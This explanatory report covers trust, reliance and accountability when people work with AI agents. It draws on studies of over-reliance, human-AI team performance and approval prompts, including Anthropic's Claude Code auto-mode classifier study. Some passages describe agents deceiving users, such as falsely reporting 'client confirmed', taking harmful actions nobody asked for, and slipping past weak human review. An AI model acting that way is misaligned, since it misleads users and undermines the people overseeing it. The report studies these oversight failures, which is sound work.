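# Human-AI teaming with deployed agents: accountability, deception and user trust

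## What do trust, reliance and accountability mean when people work with AI agents?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal through several steps and acts through tools such as a browser, a terminal or an email account. A chatbot asked about train times only produces text, while an agent running on the same language model can look up the trains, buy the ticket, add the journey to a calendar and message the person meeting the traveller. Researchers use the term "human-AI teaming" when one or more people and one or more AI systems work on a shared task and the people can direct, check or overrule the AI. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a National Academies research review largely concerned with military operations, warns against assuming the common purpose that the word "team" suggests, because goals can diverge when conditions change quickly.

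An engineering firm might give an employee an agent that answers routine email and books travel. If she tells it that she has to meet a client in Lyon on Tuesday morning, it reads her calendar, picks a flight and a hotel, pays with the company card and writes to the client to confirm the time. The company that developed the agent and sells it under its own name is the provider. The engineering firm is the deployer because it uses the agent under its own authority, and it decides such things as which accounts the agent can open and how much it can spend. The employee is the user because she gives the agent instructions and works with the results. The client and the hotel are third parties because the agent affects them but they didn't choose to use it. A freelancer who bought the same agent for herself would be both deployer and user. The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, also uses the terms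 "provider" and "deployer" and gives each its own duties.

*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people, run in May and June. Among respondents at organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, 40% said their organisation was scaling AI agents in at least one business function, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. Respondents were describing their own organisations, and most of those who used AI in their own work were executives or senior managers. A firm that is "scaling" agents may also have given them to only a few of its staff.

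Surveys show how workers say they use AI, though they cover every kind of AI, including chatbots, and not only agents. Semafor's *More US employees are using AI, poll finds* (2026) reports Gallup figures showing that 52% of US workers used AI in their jobs in the second quarter of 2026, and 15% used it daily. The research organisation Epoch AI surveyed 1,106 employed adults in July for *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026). One in five said that AI now did all or nearly all of some task that they or their team used to give to a coworker or contractor.

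### Advice and action

If the system only recommends a flight, the employee just has to judge whether the flight suits her. If the agent buys the flight, she also has to judge whether it should have bought anything yet. She can weigh a recommendation before anything happens, but she may not see a purchase until the receipt arrives, and the fare may be non-refundable.

In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) tested how much this difference matters to users. Twenty computer science undergraduates used OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's machine and can send messages, change files and execute commands, for five tasks. In one task the agent drafted and sent an email to a professor. In the other four it found a tuition deadline in a folder, compared three internship offers, made a two-day schedule, and identified the final version of an assignment and checked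 it for missing materials. After each task the students rated the agent on scales from 1 to 5.

Average trust was 3.10 for the email task and between 3.80 and 3.95 for the others. The students' wish for the agent to ask before acting averaged 4.65 for the email and no more than 2.85 for any other task. All 20 students named the missing confirmation step as the risky part, including one who acknowledged telling the agent to send the message once it was written. The researchers had classed both the email and the internship comparison as moderate-stakes tasks, but the internship comparison, where students could accept or ignore the agent's recommendation, received the highest trust. Pochampally and colleagues call the reaction to the email "delegation regret", meaning that the user accepts that the agent did the work competently but regrets that it acted without authorisation.

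The study is small, and its students came from one department and worked with a test account and invented documents. Only one task involved email, so the study could not show whether the students minded that the action was irreversible or that another person would see it. The regret reading is also uncertain because the students rated the email as the least successful of the five results (3.70, against 4.30 or more for the rest), and some of the lost trust may simply reflect a weaker piece of work. Even so, the same people, using the same agent in one 45-minute session, wanted far more control over the email it sent than over the advice it gave them on screen.

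Users can judge only the actions they know about. In the scheduling task, the agent gave its answer but also wrote a file to the student's folder, and 8 of the 20 students were surprised to find it there. That file was harmless, but an agent with access to a mailbox and a company card can do harm by sending emails or spending money without the user's knowledge.

### Trust and reliance

Researchers on automation mostly use the word "trust" to mean an attitude. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See that much later work takes as its starting point, defines it as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" under uncertainty and vulnerability. An "agent" here is a person or a piece of automation that acts on someone's behalf. Reliance is the behavior of accepting the AI's output or delegating a task to it.

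Lee and See connect trust to reliance with a sequence from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions and intentions lead to behaviour. Workload and confidence in one's own ability also affect reliance, whatever the level of trust. An operator may trust the automation and intend to use it, but have no time to engage it or find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. The employee may be quite sure that the agent can book a hotel and still book it herself, because explaining which side of the river she prefers would take longer. She may also think poorly of the agent's emails but let them go out anyway on a day when sixty messages are waiting.

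Some writers define trust as an intention rather than an attitude. In 1995, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman defined it as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party regardless of whether one can monitor or control that party. Lee and See describe this definition as the most widely accepted, but they prefer to define trust as an attitude. They argue that defining it as an intention or behaviour confuses the effects of trust with those of workload and other influences on what people do.

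*Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Benk and Sokol, 2026) points out that researchers treat well-judged trust and appropriate reliance as separate concepts but measure them in much the same way, for instance by counting how often a person follows the AI's prediction. This count cannot distinguish users who trust the AI from users who are in a hurry. For example, workers in the Epoch AI survey said that they used 66% of AI outputs unchanged or with only minor edits. This figure measures reliance, but it doesn't show whether the workers trusted the outputs or whether the outputs deserved trust. Epoch AI itself cautions that the amount of editing is not a direct measure of quality.

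### Calibrated trust

The terms for misplaced reliance come from work on automation in cockpits, ships' bridges and factories. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley distinguished misuse of automation, or relying on it too much, from disuse, or neglecting it. They linked misuse to failures of monitoring and biases in decision-making, and disuse to false alarms. If the condition an alarm detects is rare and the designer doesn't account for that, most alarms will be false and operators will stop heeding them. Lee and See give an example of each error. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene after an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit.

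The usual terms for AI are now over-reliance, accepting the AI's output or action when it is wrong, and under-reliance, rejecting it when it is right. The employee over-relies if she lets a booking for the wrong date stand, and under-relies if she redoes a correct itinerary by hand. Automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated system instead of checking for oneself, is a common cause of over-reliance.

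Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the AI is on the task at hand. Lee and See add two refinements that matter for a system with many functions. Trust has good resolution if it changes with the system's capability. If a user is almost as confident in a much worse version of the agent as in a much better one, her trust has poor resolution. Trust has functional specificity if it attaches to particular functions. For example, the employee might reasonably trust the agent to find a free slot in her calendar but doubt its reading of the airline's refund rules.

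People can over-rely on an agent even when their trust is well calibrated. Suppose the agent gets 95 of 100 bookings right, the employee believes exactly this, and nothing on the screen shows which five are wrong. If she accepts all 100, she has over-relied five times, even though her trust is perfectly calibrated. To do better, she needs a way to identify the wrong bookings or the time to check them all.

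The National Academies' committee noted experiments in which calibrated trust alone did not produce superior performance. This is partly because calibration makes no difference when the person and the machine succeed and fail on the same cases. An employee who misreads the same refund rules as the agent gains nothing from knowing how often it misreads them. The committee also quotes work that defends relying on an AI that performs worse than the person would, if doing so frees her for something more important. On that view, an employee makes no mistake by letting the agent choose a mediocre hotel while she prepares for the meeting.

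Benk and Sokol raise a more basic objection, that we can say trust matches reliability only if we know what a correct output is. That works for well-defined problems, such as finding the cheapest direct flight to Lyon. It works less well if the employee hasn't decided whether to arrive the night before, or whether the meeting needs a trip at all, and the agent's suggestions may change what she wants. They accept that trust calibration is useful when the problem is settled in advance, but object that researchers have applied it to medicine, law enforcement and personal decisions without asking whether a fixed right answer exists there. The objection has some force for agents, since people describe errands in a sentence or two and leave the agent to fill in much of the problem. It applies less to cruder errors, such as a ticket for the wrong day, where anyone can say what the right answer was.

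### Responsibility, accountability and liability

When an agent does harm, the question of who is responsible can mean who caused the harm, who is to blame for it, or who must pay for it, and each can be a different party. Suppose the agent answers an email from the client in Lyon and accepts a delivery date that the firm cannot meet. To save time, the firm's head of IT had switched off the prompt that asked for approval before the agent sent any mail. He did this although the agent had made the same mistake in a trial, which he told nobody about. Under its contract with the client, the firm must pay for late delivery.

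Moral responsibility concerns who deserves blame, and the best candidate here is the head of IT, who knew of the danger and said nothing. Accountability means having to explain an action, be judged for it and bear the consequences. The employee is accountable because the email went out from her account, her manager demands an explanation, and she loses the project. Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm or bear a penalty. The firm is liable because it owes the client money under the contract, whether or not any of its staff did wrong.

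If the trial had gone well, switching off the prompt would have looked sensible to everybody. The firm would still owe the money and the employee might still have to explain herself, but it would be hard to name a person who deserves the blame. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, and they disagree about whether such gaps are real.

Trust directly affects who is blamed. Lee and See observe that trust replaces supervision when a person cannot practically watch the work, so an employee who trusts the agent too much will check it too little. Deception weakens the checking that remains. The term here means AI behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in a person, with or without anything like intent. If an agent reports "client confirmed" when the client has not replied, the employee has a reason not to open the email thread. The client may also be misled if he thinks the employee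 wrote the agent's email and assumes that someone at the firm read it before it was sent.

When the harm is discovered, the employee is the person who could have checked and did not. Yet the provider designed the screen on which she would have had to notice the error, and the deployer chose the settings and the pace of work. Parasuraman and Riley used the term "abuse of automation" for failures that begin with such decisions, when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the effect on human performance and leave the operator to do whatever the machine does not. They held that this abuse can promote misuse and disuse by the operator.

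## How well do people judge when to rely on an AI?

Researchers can check whether a user's trust is calibrated by asking how often she expects the AI to be right and comparing her answer with its actual accuracy. If she says 90% and the AI is right 80% of the time, she trusts it ten percentage points too much. The question has to ask for a percentage, because a rating such as 4 out of 5 for trustworthiness doesn't correspond to any level of accuracy. Researchers can also observe her behavior by giving her cases with known answers and counting separately how often she follows the AI when it is right and when it is wrong.

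### Counting misplaced reliance

Suppose an AI answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. The user sees each answer and either follows it or gives her own. She follows 15 of the 20 wrong answers, so her over-reliance is 75%. She follows 76 of the 80 right answers and rejects the other 4, so her under-reliance is 5%. On the 5 questions where she rejects a wrong answer, she gets 4 right. If each question has only one right answer, she ends up with 76 + 4 = 80 right answers, the same number as the AI alone.

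If she follows only 10 of the 20 wrong answers and still corrects four out of five of those she rejects, her over-reliance falls to 50% and the score rises to 84. This assumes she doesn't become more suspicious in general. If she also rejects 8 of the right answers instead of 4, the score drops back to 80.

| User | Right answers followed (of 80) | Wrong answers followed (of 20) | Wrong answers corrected | Over-reliance | Under-reliance | Score |
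|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows nearly everything | 76 | 15 | 4 | 75% | 5% | 80 |
| Spots more errors | 76 | 10 | 8 | 50% | 5% | 84 |
| Is more suspicious of everything | 72 | 10 | 8 | 50% | 10% | 80 |

Let *a* be the AI's accuracy, *u* the user's under-reliance, *o* her over-reliance and *c* the share of rejected wrong answers that she corrects. The team's accuracy is then *a*(1 − *u*) + (1 − *a*)(1 − *o*)*c*. The team beats the AI only if (1 − *a*)(1 − *o*)*c* is larger than *au*, which means that the number of wrong answers she corrects must exceed the number of right answers she rejects. If the AI is right 80% of the time, right answers outnumber wrong ones four to one, so one extra point of under-reliance lowers the team's accuracy at least as much as four extra points of over-reliance. At 95% accuracy the ratio is nineteen to one. General suspicion therefore reduces the team's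 accuracy more as the AI improves. This calculation treats all errors as equally bad, but a payment to the wrong account may do more damage than many needless checks.

A company that logged only how often users accepted the AI's answers could not distinguish the first user, who accepted 91% of them, from someone who accepted 91% at random. Out of every 100 answers, the person accepting at random would accept about 73 right ones and 18 wrong ones.

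### Do people with AI beat the better of the two?

A team's score can be compared with that of the person working alone, or with that of whichever does better alone, the person or the AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) made both comparisons in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, a meta-analysis that pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They expressed each difference as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two average scores divided by the spread of the scores, with a correction for small samples. People with AI did clearly better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

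In most of the experiments, participants made decisions by choosing from a fixed set of options. On these tasks, the human-AI combination performed worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.27). On creation tasks, such as writing a text, it performed better (*g* = 0.19), but that estimate rests on only 34 results and the true effect could easily be zero. The difference between the two types of task was nevertheless statistically significant.

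Whether people or the AI were better at the task alone mattered even more. When people were better, the two together did better than either alone (*g* = 0.46). When the AI was better, the two together did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). One set of experiments in the sample shows both patterns with the same interface and an equally accurate AI. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI scored 73%, people 55% and the two together 69%. In identifying birds, the AI again scored 73%, but people scored 81% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to override the AI.

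The hotel result is evidence of under-reliance. Participants would have scored 73% by accepting every verdict, so to score 69% they must have rejected more correct verdicts than wrong ones. Over-reliance alone cannot explain the lower score, because accepting the AI's wrong verdicts only keeps a team from outperforming it.

The experiments in the 2024 analysis mostly used older kinds of AI, and *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on the oversight of AI systems, notes that the shortfall disappeared when Vaccaro and colleagues looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, later covered only generative AI and found 420 papers with 1,955 results, almost none of which overlapped with the earlier set. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) and again did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.35, interval −0.52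 to −0.18), which counts against the idea that better AI was solving the problem.

Only 171 of those results, from 54 experiments, can be used for the second comparison, because most researchers never tested the AI alone. When the team left out eight outlying experiments, the shortfall shrank to −0.20. AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction, and the three researchers checked only samples of 30 papers at each stage. The existence of a shortfall is therefore more certain than its size. The team also included only peer-reviewed papers, which excludes much of the work on the newest models.

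In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) argue that the design of the experiments accounts for part of the shortfall. In the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis, they found that a typical experiment gave participants one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only 10 of the papers included conditions with such feedback. With feedback, human–AI teams did slightly better on average than the better of the human or the AI alone (*g* = 0.12), and without it they did slightly worse (*g* = −0.17), though neither figure was clearly different from zero. The difference was larger when the AI also explained its answers (*g* = 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without).

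None of the experiments directly compared feedback with no feedback, so some other difference between the studies may explain the gap. Feedback is still a plausible explanation, since people can't learn which answers to reject without finding out which were wrong. Outside the laboratory, people find out about some errors but not others. The employee whose agent books her flights will notice a wrong date by the time she gets to the airport, but she may never learn that a cheaper fare existed.

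### Experts with AI teammates

Quiz players get regular feedback and care about winning. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) reports on two trivia tournaments in which 23 experienced players, in nine teams, played 24 matches alongside 16 AI agents. Entrants in an open competition built the agents from models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer models have since overtaken.

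On one type of question, the first player to buzz answers for the whole team, and a wrong answer can lose points. An AI teammate could buzz by itself unless the humans had muted it, so the humans had to decide whether to let it act before they knew what it would do. Gor and colleagues recorded 387 such delegation decisions. In one match, an agent answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence after a few words about a large-headed man in a colourful top hat. The right answer was Christ, and the team immediately asked to mute the agent.

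Eight of the nine teams scored more points by muting their agents than they would have by leaving them on. These teams achieved 79% of the gain possible with perfect foresight. But only 9% of muting decisions came at the best moment. Another 73% showed over-reliance because they came too late, when the agent might already have lost points. The remaining 18% showed under-reliance because they came too early, by almost ten questions on average, which was a larger error than in the late decisions.

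In the other type of question, the humans agreed on an answer, saw the answers of two AI teammates with confidence scores and explanations, and then gave a final answer. Across 1,440 of these adoption decisions, the teams' first answers were right 42.6% of the time, and a randomly chosen AI teammate's answer was right 59.2% of the time. The teams' final answers were right 81.4% of the time, which is higher than the 77.5% they would have got by always picking the better of their two AI answers with hindsight.

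The meta-analyses mostly failed to find this kind of gain, and the tournament's design helps to explain it. The question writers tried to write questions that would expose different weaknesses in people and AI, and the National Academies' committee had noted that good calibration is of little use without such differences. The teams also got better at choosing between the two AIs when they disagreed. On the hardest questions, their rate of picking the right one rose from 27% to 88% over the rounds.

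In the study by Gor and colleagues, teams gave up a right answer for a wrong AI answer in only 1.5% of cases, and failed to adopt a right AI answer in 3.7%. These rates are not comparable with the 75% and 5% in the worked example, because the study counted over-reliance only where the team had started with the right answer. The worked example counts every wrong AI answer that the user follows, even when she had no idea of the answer herself.

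The averages are low, but teams did worse in some situations. When a team's wrong answer matched that of one AI teammate, the team passed over the right answer about 60% of the time. When both AIs agreed on a wrong answer, teams abandoned their own right answers more than 10% of the time. In both situations people treated agreement as proof, which led to under-reliance in the first and over-reliance in the second.

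### Why people misjudge

One cause is that people judge AI output partly by its surface. Gor and colleagues compared which features of an AI's explanation predicted a right answer and which predicted whether human players would choose it. A language model's rating of how well the explanation showed an understanding of the question predicted correctness 76% of the time. The players' choices were more closely associated with the presence of quotations (70%) and similarity of wording (66%). Confidence scores helped very little. When players relied on them to decide, they were right 52% of the time.

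The risk is greater when the output is long and looks finished. Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, watched 20 professionals at a large technology company, including designers, product managers and data scientists, spend 30 minutes on a task the company had used in hiring. They used the coding agent GitHub Copilot to build a model that predicts which employees will leave. The dataset did not record who had left, as participants could read in the instructions. They had to create a substitute for that record, and by default the agent built it from the same variables it then used to make its predictions. The resulting model scored 90% accuracy or more because it was reproducing the agent's definition of who had left.

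Fifteen participants produced a model, and 11 of the models had this flaw. None of the 11 people responsible noticed it, although four of them counted as experts. Eight of the 20 participants couldn't say afterwards whether the dataset recorded departures. In a separate exercise without AI, 70% noticed that an analysis had left out an important group of people, but nobody noticed that its text treated a correlation of −0.005, which is practically zero, as a real negative relationship. To catch that error, they had to check the claim against a number elsewhere in the document, whereas the omission was visible in the text itself.

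Early impressions also carry over from one task to the next. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, had 240 people use what looked like a single AI assistant for three tasks in random order. The researchers scripted its answers to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel planning and 90% on questions about pictures. Each task had ten rounds. In each round, participants either answered themselves or let the AI answer, then saw the right answer and estimated the AI's chance of being right next time.

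When a participant's estimate was ten points higher at the end of one task, their starting estimate for the next was about three points higher. Biswas and colleagues treat a full reset between tasks as the rational response, which is debatable because someone who knows nothing about an assistant can reasonably take good grammar as weak evidence of general quality. In this experiment, however, that evidence was worthless, and real assistants can also be much better at one job than another.

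Within each task, participants revised their beliefs about the AI's accuracy in the right direction but too slowly. Biswas and colleagues compared these revisions with Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating beliefs on evidence. In their model, the belief should move by (*f* − *m*)/(*n* + *t*) after each round, where *f* is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, *m* is the current belief, *t* is the number of rounds so far and *n* is the weight of the initial belief, measured in imagined past rounds. For example, if a user initially believes the AI is right 70% of the time, and holds this belief as firmly as if she had already seen ten rounds, a wrong first answer should lower her belief by 0.7/11, or about 6.4 percentage points. Participants moved only about half as far as the rule required, so her belief would fall by roughly 3.3 points. They also moved less than their own earlier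 answers implied, because the researchers had worked out *n* by asking them how they would react to one right or one wrong answer.

Slow learning about an AI's reliability leads to both over-reliance and under-reliance. Users who start with too much trust keep accepting wrong answers after the evidence should have made them more cautious, while those who start with too little keep rejecting correct ones.

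People also weigh the AI against themselves, and they don't always know how good they are. In the study by Biswas and colleagues, a ten-point higher belief in the AI raised the odds of delegating by about a fifth, while ten points more confidence in one's own ability lowered them by about a seventh. Users will therefore tend to under-rely on the AI if they overrate themselves and over-rely on it if they underrate themselves. Similarly, in the quiz tournaments, some of the strongest teams under-relied on the AI and some of the weakest over-relied, though with nine teams this is only suggestive. Ma and colleagues cite an experiment by Becker and others in which software developers believed AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 20% slower.

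The evidence on workload is less direct, because none of these experiments varied participants' workload. Ma and colleagues did set a tight time limit on a task that job applicants had been given several days to do. The participants who understood their results best had completed 30% of the required work on average, compared with 76% for those who understood least. One expert handed everything to three subordinate agents, did not look at their intermediate work and ran out of time before he could review the result. Checking leaves people less time to finish, and an agent produces material much faster than a person can read it. This fits Lee and See's observation that workload changes reliance whatever the level of trust, but measuring the size of the effect would require an experiment that varied the time available.

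### Reported trust and actual reliance

Researchers often study reliance by asking people how much they trust a system, but the answers can be a poor guide to behaviour. *Trust and Calibration in AI-mediated Decision Support under Conditions of Risk*, a review of studies on risky decisions, concludes that when reported trust drops, reliance does not consistently drop with it. People may say they trust a system less after it fails but continue to follow it much as before.

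For *Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026) built a tool that helps researchers write systematic literature reviews, which are structured surveys of the existing research on a question. The tool required users to confirm the results at several points. Sixty-three people, mostly students and researchers, tried it for about 15 minutes. When asked how far they trusted its summaries and reports without additional human checking, 22 chose 4 or 5 on a five-point scale, 22 chose 3, and 19 chose 1 or 2.

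Islam and colleagues conclude that the 22 more trusting participants would accept unchecked output. It is concerning that so many people were this trusting after 15 minutes, but the question measured their attitude, and nobody completed a full review. A participant who chose 4 might still read every citation before putting their name to the text, and some of the 19 sceptics might stop checking as a deadline approached.

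Ma and colleagues compared what participants reported with what they did. Participants who reported more trust in AI before the session were more confident in their results afterwards (a rank correlation of 0.68, where 1 is a perfect match), but their work was no more complete or valid. The researchers also asked participants how involved they usually stay when they work with an agent, from 1 (the agent works alone) to 5 (the human is fully involved), and then rated their actual involvement on the same scale. Seven of the 12 novices were less involved than they had claimed, and none was more involved. Of the eight experts, three were less involved than they had claimed and five were more involved. The unfamiliar task may explain some of this gap, since the question was about their normal work.

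In the study by Biswas and colleagues, people's beliefs predicted their choices well, but participants had just estimated the AI's chance of getting the next item right when they decided whether to use it for that item. When people say only whether they trust AI in general, deadlines, habit and lack of skill can have far more influence on whether they then use it. One designer in the study by Ma and colleagues had reported less willingness to delegate than anyone else, but she delegated anyway because she did not know how to do the task herself. She ended up with high mental strain and no confidence in the result.

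### From single answers to whole tasks

Most of this evidence comes from people who received one piece of advice at a time. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 meta-analysis, the AI gave its input and a human made the final decision. Biswas and colleagues defend such simple designs because much real use has the same form, such as when a programmer accepts or ignores a suggested line of code. They also argue that researchers need to understand single decisions before they can understand long collaborations. The habits they found, such as learning slowly and carrying impressions from one task to another, probably also apply to agents, because they come from the user. If anything, impressions carry over more easily when one agent handles email, travel and spreadsheets in the same window.

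The rates of over-reliance and under-reliance carry over to agents much less well, because an agent makes many decisions during a task and its errors accumulate. If an agent gets each of ten steps right 95% of the time, and its errors are independent and never corrected, it will complete only about 60% of such tasks without a mistake. A user who has judged it by single answers may therefore expect far too much of it. Agents can also correct their own errors, which makes the true figure hard for users to guess.

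These rates also leave out decisions that the user never sees, such as the unexpected file in the OpenClaw study by Pochampally and colleagues. Asking for approval before each action would show users more of these decisions but create other problems. In the study by Ma and colleagues, one designer sent the agent only two prompts. He pasted in the instructions and asked for a plan, then later asked whether the result included everything required. His work was 100% complete, but he could not explain how the model worked and had missed its central flaw. In these rates, this would count as accepting one wrong piece of advice, but he had let the agent choose what to predict, which data to use and how to test the result, without treating any of these as a choice.

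Under-reliance also differs with an agent because it can leave work undone. Another designer in the same study spent the session asking the agent questions and ended with almost nothing built. His caution was reasonable given how often the agent's models were flawed, but an employer would still have had no result.

In their 2026 meta-analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found that human-AI teams did better, relative to the better of the two alone, when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task than when both worked on the same part. This is encouraging for delegation to agents, which can divide work this way. However, the researchers describe the comparison as exploratory, and they did not correct for the many such comparisons they made. The division also has to follow real strengths, so the user must know what the agent does well and what she does well herself.

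## Does approving an agent's actions amount to supervising it?

An agent uses an approval prompt to request permission before it acts. A coding agent might ask before it runs a command, and an AI travel agent before it pays for a flight. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) observes that the major agent platforms have converged on much the same process. The agent pauses before a consequential action, gives a person structured information about it, and continues only after an explicit, recorded decision.

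In practice, an approval prompt guarantees only that somebody clicked, though its purpose is to ensure that a person has judged each consequential action acceptable before it happens. The click amounts to a judgement only if the user reads the request and can tell from it what the action will do.

Users often can't tell what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of incidents involving agents and users' files, and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the approval prompt showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the user can't see what the script contains.

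### A dangerous command in the middle of a session

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask users for approval by default before running commands or changing files. In August 2026 the company made "auto mode" the default on several of its plans. In this mode, an AI classifier reviews proposed actions in place of the user and sorts them into acceptable and dangerous ones. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) defends the change with a study of how well people had been reviewing commands themselves.

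A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were taking part in an evaluation but not which behaviour it would measure. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because only the text on the screen had changed.

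Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. Their refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), and its block rate did not fall as sessions got longer.

Anthropic also reports that the classifier alone blocked 800 commands and the tester alone blocked 6. Both must therefore have blocked 143 − 6 = 137 commands, which leaves 1,053 − 137 − 800 − 6 = 110 that passed both.

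| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Adding the testers to the classifier would have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked only from 89.0% to 89.6%, so more than one in ten would still have run. The testers refused 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, where a second check would have been most useful.

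Anthropic sells both the product and the replacement for human review, and it published these results to justify switching users to the replacement. The testers also worked on dummy projects, so they would not have lost any of their own work by approving a deletion, as a real developer could. This probably made them less careful than real users, although knowing that they were being evaluated may have made them more careful.

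The fall from 17% to 5% looks like fatigue, but it could also reflect which testers reached 50 prompts. Testers who approve everything without reading get through prompts faster, so they may be overrepresented in that group. Only placing the dangerous command at random would rule this out.

The choice of commands also favoured the classifier. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version of the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses the company examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. A user has an advantage in such cases because she knows what she meant. The testers could not use this advantage, because they had no projects of their own and the commands they saw were dangerous whatever anyone had meant.

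Anthropic called the switch "arguably a regression" for a user who already reviews every action carefully. The August announcement still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to production systems.

The earlier version of the classifier blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 from Anthropic's own staff, so its score did not come from blocking a large share of all actions.

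Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. These users had real work to lose. However, they chose their own mode, possibly to suit the work, a model graded the harm, and the percentages apply only to flagged sessions.

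### What a 97% approval rate can mean

In everyday use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. This figure alone is weak evidence of whether they read the prompts. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a reviewer who refuses only the dangerous ones will approve 99.9% of requests, while someone who approves without reading will approve 100%.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, so they don't accept everything they are shown. Anthropic takes the contrast with commands as a sign that users scrutinise plans more. But plans also contain more to disagree with. A developer may reject a plan because she prefers another approach, but she has little reason to reject a request to list the files in a folder.

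One explanation for the high approval rate is habituation, in which people stop paying attention to a prompt they have seen so often. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. When asked how they handle requests, 47.7% said they read them carefully and 20.6% said they approved them by default. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". These answers are self-reported, and the researchers suspect that the true share who have become less careful is higher.

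Alternatively, users may sensibly trust an agent whose requests are nearly always safe, and save their attention for the riskier ones. In the same survey, 76.6% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or obtain higher privileges. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), a modelling study, argues for rationing attention by comparing a system that refers five actions a day to a human reviewer with one that refers five hundred. The second nominally provides more oversight but has the worse outcome, because the reviewer tires and starts approving everything.

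Most of Anthropic's testers did not notice a clearly dangerous command among routine ones, which is evidence against the view that people ration their attention well when approving an agent's actions. The evidence would be stronger if the testers had been protecting their own files.

The third reading is that experienced users have replaced approval with monitoring. In Anthropic's study of Claude Code use, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Interruptions rose too, from 5% of turns (the agent's work between starting and stopping) among people with around 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced users.

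Anthropic concludes that new users check each step before the agent takes it, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* offers terms for this shift. It defines an agent's autonomy by the user's role, on a scale from operator to observer, and treats the level as a design decision that need not depend on the agent's capability.

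The interruption data only weakly support the monitoring interpretation. The technology news site The Decoder wrote of the same figures that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks, and that new users approve each step partly because the product was set up that way. People who reach 750 sessions are also a select group, since those who disliked the agent will have stopped using it.

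Interrupting an agent isn't necessarily supervising it either. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). A user who stops the agent because it is slow may not have been watching for harm. Even a vigilant user can intervene too late, because the median turn lasts about 45 seconds and sending an email takes much less.

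Monitoring may also work better for code than for other tasks, because developers can test a program before they release it. In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, 52.3% of practitioners said they check the result once the agent has finished. But by the time the employee checks the message in which her agent promised a client a delivery date, the client has already read it.

An organisation could test which of these readings fits its staff. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes tracking whether reviewers spend less time on each review while approving just as much, or whether they spend no more time when the agent's work becomes more complex. It also suggests planting known errors to see whether reviewers catch them. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends similar tests, with the planted actions blocked before they can take effect. It points out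 that if approvals are a formality, the agent is more autonomous than the firm's policy states. For example, a bank might then believe that a person authorises every payment when its system is making payments by itself.

### Which actions people want to approve

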